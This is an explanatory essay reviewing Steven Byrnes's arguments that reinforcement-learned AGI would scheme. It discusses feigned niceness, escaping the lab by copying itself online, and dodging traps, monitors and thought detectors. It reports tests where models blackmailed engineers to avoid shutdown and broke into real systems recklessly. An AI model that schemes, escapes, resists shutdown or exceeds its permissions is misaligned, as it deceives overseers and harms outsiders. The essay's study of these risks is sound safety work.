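Another commenter doubted that ruthlessness would work, arguing that someone who only pretended to care about friends would soon lose them, because people read each other well and keeping up two stories takes effort. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television drama and then its actors. He says most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons. A ruthless agent could also act kindly whenever that served its goals. He admits that evolution looks like a counterexample, since it gave people love and curiosity instead of a ruthless drive to have grandchildren. He answers that evolution had no way to build that drive into a brain,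 and that humans plan too poorly to have made good use of it. He doesn't think either limit would apply to an ASI.

The commenter's better point was that developers can look inside an AI in a way that friends can't look inside each other. Byrnes agrees that this could help detect scheming, but he expects developers to find scheming every time they retrain the AI. He thinks training it until the signs disappeared would teach it to hide its thoughts.

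### Why he thinks current LLMs are mostly sincere

Byrnes doesn't apply this argument to the LLMs of 2024 and 2025. He agrees with the great majority of alignment researchers, who find it implausible that Claude is secretly a scheming sociopath. His reason is that these models copy patterns from internet text, where nice behaviour usually stays nice because people's niceness usually isn't the first step of a plot.

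Byrnes illustrates this with three pie charts, one for each stage of training, which he admits are oversimplified. Each chart divides a model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy output. Byrnes gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the charts work.

| Stage | Sincerely nice | Nice until an opportunity comes | Incoherent, grumpy and so on |
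|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| After RLHF | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| After RLVR | 65% | 30% | 5% |

RLHF removes most of the incoherent behaviour, because human raters dislike it. But raters can't tell sincere niceness from feigned niceness, so both grow and the ratio between them stays at nine to one. RLVR then rewards a model for succeeding at tasks by whatever means work. Byrnes expects this to enlarge the scheming share and shrink the other two.

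Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more competent but also makes more of their niceness feigned rather than sincere. He thinks developers can reduce this loss of sincerity for a given gain in competence. For example, early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers could fix those. He doesn't know whether developers can eliminate the loss entirely.

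Byrnes supports the last chart partly with the general argument about search and partly with reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than older ones. Those reports are only weak support, because a model that falsely says its code works isn't necessarily behaving well to hide something else. Byrnes makes this distinction himself in the comments. He says that ordinary methods should be able to fix obvious lying and cheating, and that his real worry is AIs that behave well until they can get away with betrayal.

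### Must LLMs become ruthless or fall short?

Byrnes doesn't think LLMs are a safe route to superintelligence. He expects them to keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case he argues that they will never reach superintelligence and some other kind of AI will. The alternative is that someone finds a way to take LLMs far beyond human knowledge by making them rely on consequentialism, which he argues would make them ruthless. He thinks it hardly matters for safety which of these happens.

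Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no training data from outside. To invent science and technology from scratch, as humans did, they would have to store each new field of knowledge and build on it. Byrnes doubts that a context window could hold it all, so he argues that the models' weights would have to keep changing.

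There would then have to be some way to choose which new idewent into the weights. Human text couldn't guide the choice, because no human would have written about these fields. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects that their errors would build up until they were producing nonsense. If they kept the ideas that led to good results, the process would rest on consequentialism. He thinks the new learning would gradually dilute, over centuries, what the models had picked up from human text, including their niceness.

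A commenter asked whether good notes could replace changes to the weights, much as clever people who could remember only the past hour might manage with notes. Byrnes doubts it. He imagines a long line of people who have never seen linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to absorb the existing concepts well enough to add to them, however good the notes were.

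Several readers looked for an outcome between these two. One argued that an LLM might become a consequentialist with human-like goals because it began by imitating humans. Another thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep an LLM's character good by training that character throughout the process, but was less sure about ASI. People often judge new experiences by their existing values, which can strengthen those values. An LLM might likewise check each new idea against its existing character before learning from it.

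This seems to me the weakest point in Byrnes's either/or argument.

Byrnes shows that selection by results would push towards ruthlessness, but not that the AI must end up ruthless if developers keep pushing the other way. In the interview with Liron Shapira, he calls the question awkward because he has to make up a learning process that he doesn't believe is possible. He concedes in the comments that if LLMs did reach ASI by thinking at length and then training on their own best output, that might be better than what he expects.

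### What recent models show

Shapira told Byrnes that he had become slightly less worried after using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had once expected an AI with even a small task to try to take control of everything around it, but coding agents did the work and then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes, who put the chance of doom at 90% when pressed, answered that Claude's niceness isn't evidence either way about more powerful future AI.

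Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, took a different view in a December 2025 talk, arguing that people who count alignment failures as evidence should count successes too. He said that pretraining gives AIs human concepts and human-like personas to draw on, and that models are plausibly getting close to being able to scheme systematically. Yet nobody had seen a model conclude that its ideal world differed from humanity's and that it should therefore take over. He accepted that scheming would make this kind of evidence unreliable, because a scheming model would try to mislead the people testing it.

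For brain-like AGI, Byrnes's answer largely follows from his premises, since such an AI would lack the niceness that LLMs copy from text. But he also predicts that LLMs will become more ruthless as they rely more on reinforcement learning, and recent models provide evidence about this prediction.

Some evidence suggests that developers can get the capability gains of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with less harm to a model's behavior. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* reported that Claude 3.7 visibly gamed its objectives in everyday use, and that Claude 4 did so much less after Anthropic worked on the problem. By early 2026, Byrnes himself was saying that the labs had learned to limit the damage from RLVR.

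Other misbehaviour seems to have come from pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes did things like blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models* adds that a faulty reward signal was not the cause, and that the usual chat-based RLHF hadn't covered models acting through tools. This fits Byrnes's view that LLMs copy what they read, but not his description of internet text as purely a source of sincere niceness.

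Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one of these tests to about zero. Training it directly on similar cases improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. The advice training probably drew on ideas about good conduct that the model already had from human text, so it may not work on an AI that never learned by imitation. It is also unclear how long such gains last in LLMs. In a report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic says it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

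The most serious evidence comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. In four security tests, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic missed one of the four cases when it first searched 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of 481 million found no others. The assessment leaves out a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic describes that test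 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Byrnes would more or less expect a model to pursue tasks recklessly if its training rewarded success by any means. But his diagram doesn't include a model that does harm openly. The incidents are evidence that capable LLMs can ignore outsiders' interests while working on a task, but they are much weaker evidence that the models are only pretending when they behave well at other times.

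People disagree about how much of this carries over to a different kind of AI. Greenblatt commented on Byrnes's second essay that he expects RLHF and methods for looking inside models and controlling untrusted ones to transfer to AI built more like MuZero. If he is right, experience with LLMs will help even if their niceness doesn't carry over.

Byrnes has described results that would confuse him, though he says being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model entirely by RLVR and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RLVR changed a model's written reasoning until it no longer resembled any language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if well-behaved models began to produce results that their base models had essentially no chance of producing. The Claude models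 all started from pretraining on human text, so they can't be examples of the first case, which would confuse him most.

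## Could its programmers write a reward function that makes it care about people?

Byrnes pictures the source code of a brain-like AGI as having an empty slot marked "reward function". He says nobody knows what to write there so that the finished AGI won't try to kill everyone. The reward function may be only a tiny part of the program, but it largely determines what the agent will want. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, which gets better and better at winning board games when the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swapped the signs, a program that would have become superhuman at winning Reversi would become superhuman at losing it.

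Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning (RL) typically has a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function, and the rest is about how to maximize it. Yann LeCun, David Silver and Rich Sutton, who all hope to build agents of roughly this kind, have at least proposed what the reward function could be. Byrnes thinks their proposals would fail, but he gives them credit because most people in the field don't propose anything. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), he says that many researchers and companies are trying to build such agents anyway.

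### Two ways a reward can go wrong

In specification gaming, an agent earns reward in a way the programmer didn't intend. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The reward was the game's score, which goes up when the boat hits targets along the course. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles hitting them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

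Byrnes says people who work on LLMs now treat the problem of an AI pursuing what its programmers wrote instead of what they meant almost as a joke about literal-minded genies, because chatbots give sensible help to someone who wants to make paperclips. He argues that a brain-like AGI wouldn't have the human habits that chatbots pick up from text, so its desires would follow the reward function as written, whatever the programmers had meant by it.

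Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the reward function and the value function, the agent's learned guess at reward. The agent uses this guess to choose plans, but the guess can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything it has tried. Trying the plan usually corrects the error. Suppose the agent rates a new plan at 8 and the reward turns out to be −100. With the learning rate of 0.2 from the noodle example, the rating drops to 8 + 0.2 × (−108) = −13.6, and the agent is unlikely to try the plan again. Byrnes thinks LLM researchers overrate this problem because they are used to models that finish training before anyone uses them, while a brain-like AGI would keep learning from everything it did.

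Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is for irreversible actions. If the agent has already rewritten its own reward function, or sent a copy of itself out of the laboratory, a correction comes too late. The second is for experiences that the agent deliberately avoids. People who refuse an addictive drug never feel the reward that would make them crave it, so they go on wanting not to become addicts. An AGI might likewise avoid situations in which its reward function would change its goals. That could protect good goals as well as bad ones, but he generally expects goal misgeneralization to make things worse.

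### Could a trained judge fill the slot?

The obvious fix is to have people label many examples of AI behaviour as good or bad, train a classifier on the labels, and use its output as the reward. RLHF does roughly this for LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes debates the idea with an imaginary LLM researcher.

Byrnes answers that RLHF is much easier because it only slightly adjusts a pretrained model, and developers may add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. If training goes too far, the model may learn to print odd text that the classifier happens to score highly, such as "bean bean bean". The imaginary researcher replies that an AI that prints "bean" is harmless, and asks why the same mistake would be dangerous in a brain-like AGI.

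Byrnes replies that an LLM breaks down in this way because its abilities didn't come from RL. In a brain-like AGI, RL would build all the behaviour, so light training would leave an agent that did little more than writhe around, while heavy training would produce a competent agent that pursued whatever the classifier mistakenly rewarded. People sometimes carry out moon landings and palace coups at the first attempt, and he expects the same of a brain-like AGI. The Coast Runners agent is weak evidence for his view, because it became very good at the wrong thing, but only inside one game.

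Some readers still thought a learned judge could work. One argued that judging is often easier than doing, and that developers can make the judge as capable as the agent by building both from the same kind of model. He added that learned filters already work well, since it is hard to write spam that gets past one. But he also quoted DeepSeek's researchers, who trained one of their reasoning models without a learned reward model because they feared the reasoning model would learn to exploit it.

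Byrnes replied that it is hard to judge whether an AI would copy itself onto the internet if it has never had the chance. A judge as capable as an agent that plans and learns would have to plan and learn towards good ends, so it would itself have to be an aligned AGI, which nobody knows how to make. Engineers improve spam filters by seeing what gets through and fixing the filter, but that method doesn't help if an AI's first serious failure is an escape.

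Others suggested an LLM judge that applies a constitution written in ordinary language, since it could assess whether an action was in the right spirit. Byrnes gives the same answer as he does for classifiers. A commenter who agreed with him said a strong optimizer would exploit whatever the words left vague. When someone asked whether 500 lines of Python would also have loopholes, the reply was that almost any 500 lines would be just as bad. The choice between code and language may therefore matter less than Byrnes's essay suggests, because either way someone has to find a reward that holds up when a very capable agent searches for ways around it.

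A commenter on a later post proposed a statistical fix in which the judge estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from each score. A familiar plan rated 20 with a standard deviation of 1 would get 15, while an exotic plan rated 100 with a standard deviation of 30 would get −50. The agent would have a reason to investigate the exotic plan cautiously before trying it. This might well prevent the bean problem and more dangerous versions of it. It would help much less against a fraud so well hidden that the judge's uncertainty stayed low.

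### Not doing wrong, or not getting caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), condensed from a longer post called *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes expects "behaviorist" reward functions to produce agents that follow the rules unless they can get away with breaking them. A reward function is behaviorist in his sense if it depends only on what someone could observe from outside, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a classifier that reads an LLM's output. Such a function can penalize a lie only if the lie is discovered.

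Byrnes describes a failure in which an AI in a laboratory wants to secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal. If the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, for example, the copy could pay for more computing power or hire human ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that this only shows escape would be a good strategy, and that RL often fails to find good strategies. He spends most of the post answering objections.

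Developers could set traps by offering the AI fake chances to escape and punishing it whenever it took one. Byrnes compares this AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times. The prisoner has learned which escapes fail, but he still wants to get out. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, nobody would expect him to stay. Similarly, someone who buys a lousy scone becomes more careful about choosing scones but still likes good ones. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on an AI's motives, but not as the main way of shaping them.

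Byrnes thinks an agent could learn to follow the rules except when it can break them secretly. Some hope that training would favor "follow the rules" without that exception, because it is simpler. But he says that if MuZero can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue, a far more capable agent can surely learn when it is likely to get caught.

The best criticism came from a commenter who pointed out that each reward covers a limited stretch of time. The agent should learn to seek power only if power increases its reward within that stretch, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that people can plan much further ahead than their experience of reward extends, and mentioned his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The commenter also thought Byrnes was assuming that the scheming AI would have no flaws while the AIs monitoring it would have many. The commenter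 argued that the monitors only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them.

Byrnes revised the post in response. He now grants that AI assistants might keep an equally capable AI from drifting too far towards scheming. But he maintains that the AI would still want to escape if it knew it could get away with it. He compares it to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and may sincerely want to go to outer space. It is trivial to stop the child from going but hard to stop him from wanting to. An AI's desire to escape matters less as long as its monitors can match its abilities.

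### An agent that keeps changing

Even if a reward function produced good motives, they might not stay good. Byrnes writes that, whatever a brain-like AGI's intentions at one moment, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". As it learns, he expects it to understand its surroundings in new ways and see options that it didn't have when its programmers tested it.

Many safety researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones, an approach called amplified oversight. Byrnes thinks LLMs are trustworthy enough for this but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. The supervisor would also have to learn the stronger system's new concepts to assess them, and learning them could change the supervisor's own motives.

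He also doubts that spot checks would work. If an AI has spent six months planning a new company, each decision draws on what it has learned about that business, so a supervisor checking one decision in a thousand would first need most of the same knowledge. This seems too strong as a general rule, since outside auditors know far less about a company than its managers do and still catch some frauds. But they miss others, and would presumably miss more if a manager thought much faster and better than they did.

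The commenter who criticized Byrnes's view of monitors suggested starting with a human who isn't scheming and using each trusted assistant to help oversee the next, slightly stronger AI. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written then, but he still rejects the approach because of these problems with supervision. Another commenter hoped that LLMs trained with more and more RL would give researchers intermediate systems to practise on, but conceded that the last step, to a complete agent, would still be frightening because earlier methods might fail there.

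### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Byrnes's alternative is a non-behaviorist reward function, which depends partly on what the agent is thinking. A few already exist, such as the curiosity rewards that some RL agents get for encountering things that are new to them. These count as non-behaviorist because what is new depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes says curiosity makes alignment harder, so a non-behaviorist reward function also has to respond to the right thoughts.

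Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on innate brain circuits that pick up something about a person's own thoughts and feed it into their reward. On his account, cruelty can therefore feel bad to someone like Alice, the nurse alone with her dying daughter, even when nobody will find out. He likens this to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the practice of reading what is happening inside a neural network. An AGI with a reward like this could not avoid the penalty just by hiding an action from its programmers.

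Byrnes guesses that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into people with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. One reader thought human values were far too complex for a programmer to write down. Byrnes answered that much of the complexity comes from what people learn and think during their lives. He said a brain-like AGI could in principle do the same, so its programmers would only have to supply the drives.

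But an agent might learn to fake the right thoughts as well. A commenter on the "behaviorist" post argued that such an agent could still learn to follow the rules unless it could get away with breaking them, and would have one more detector to fool. Byrnes partly agreed. He said he hoped to write more about how, "and if", his pessimistic argument breaks down for certain non-behaviorist rewards, and he named the lack of a detailed account as the post's main weakness. The human example is only partly reassuring. Most people don't try to get rid of their compassion, but some do take Ozempic to get around hunger, as Byrnes noted in another discussion. An AGI that could edit its own code could get around a drive much more directly.

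The research has so far produced hypotheses about the brain but no reward function that Byrnes would trust. In December 2025 he wrote that his hypotheses still needed much more work, especially experiments and data on how neurons connect. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), he reported some progress towards a general principle behind human social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he still called those instincts a "possible jumping-off point". He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway.

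The programmers could also ask an early AGI to design the reward function. In the same notes, Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI would at best try to produce a plan that pleased them, and that people often find incorrect alignment plans convincing. A commenter on the notes no longer accepts this argument.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees with Byrnes that alignment researchers can learn from how the hardwired part of the brain trains the part that learns. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses RL, though Byrnes thinks much of that dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

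Safe motives may also not need to resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to do something dangerous. That would give programmers more reward functions to choose from. But the essay also notes that an AI with long-term goals might still look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to a forbidden plan that its other motives allow.

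### Why Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky

Byrnes is pessimistic, but he thinks technical alignment is more tractable than Yudkowsky does. They disagree partly about the comparison with evolution. Evolution selected innate drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting two similar steps in AI, whereas he expects programmers to write the drives directly, which he considers "probably better". A commenter objected that the extra step comes back if programmers train a reward model instead of writing a reward function. Byrnes thinks learned reward models are doomed, so on his view programmers have this advantage over evolution only if someone can work out what to write.

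They also seem to differ over consequentialism. A pure consequentialist compares plans only by how the world will look after it has acted, mainly long after. Byrnes expects any ASI to have some preferences like this, but thinks it could have others too. An ASI that wants a particular woman to end up with power might lock her away somewhere safe, gather all the power it could and hand it over later. If it wanted her to have power throughout, it would presumably have to let her correct it or shut it down.

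Byrnes considers several reasons why an ASI might become a pure consequentialist anyway. Competition from more single-minded AIs doesn't worry him much, because he expects one AI to dominate, and it wouldn't have to be a pure consequentialist to keep rivals from emerging. He is less sure whether the AI's own reflection would eliminate its other preferences, but he thinks it probably wouldn't, because someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their full intelligence into it and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around. Training does scare him, because it selects for high reward and so pushes agents to pursue reward by any means. He hopes non-behaviorist rewards can prevent this, so this part of his optimism depends on research he hasn't finished.

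Jeremy Gillen, who had commented on a draft of the essay, objected that Yudkowsky never said AIs would care only about future outcomes. Byrnes cited an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that coherent agents behave as if they maximize a utility function, a numerical score for how much they want each outcome. Byrnes said that any sequence of actions maximizes some utility function, so the argument predicts nothing unless Yudkowsky assumes that utility depends on future states of the world. Gillen replied that Yudkowsky makes the goal clear in each example and even allows for a preference about how it feels to make a decision. Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he added a note to *Foom & Doom 2* saying that he might be misreading Yudkowsky and that readers could instead ask why anyone might expect AIs to care only about future outcomes.

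Gillen's other objection applies whatever Yudkowsky meant. An AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same, because that leads to more human lives. An AI with a rule that it must not commit murder itself doesn't have the same reason to pass the rule on. Gillen compared such a rule to disgust at picking up insects. A disgusted person may be happy to let someone else do it or to build a machine to do it, and might choose to get rid of the disgust if it got in the way. He concluded that rules need extra machinery to survive self-modification and pass to successors.

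Greenblatt thought disgust was a poor comparison. He asked Gillen to imagine an AI that deeply values integrity and is told to build a successor with integrity, and to admit it if it wouldn't really try. He thinks such an AI would either do the job properly or say that it wouldn't, rather than look for loopholes. If developers managed to instil something close to human integrity, he would expect it to be fairly stable, and he thinks they could test for it as long as the AI wasn't scheming. Even so, he sees a substantial chance of catastrophe.

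Gillen agreed that this would work if Greenblatt's assumptions held. But he said nobody knows how to build such motives so that they hold as the AI gets smarter and finds new options. He also asked how humans implement integrity, which is close to what Byrnes is trying to find out. Byrnes suggested that people feel responsible for what they make, so someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has still been a bad friend. He wasn't sure whether this sense of responsibility would survive enough philosophical reflection.

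Byrnes also thinks programmers can be less exact about an AI's preferences than Yudkowsky believes. An AI that ran the universe forever according to its own preferences would need those preferences to be almost perfect. If an ASI can have other kinds of preferences, it could instead set up a long period of reflection and accept whatever people decided, or hand its power to a person or an institution. Byrnes admits that this might lead to permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not to extinction. One commenter argued that choosing what an ASI should aim for deserves as much work as technical alignment, and that the public should take part. Byrnes agreed that more thought would be useful, but he expects technical limits to leave programmers few goals to choose from, and he said they don't yet know how to install any.
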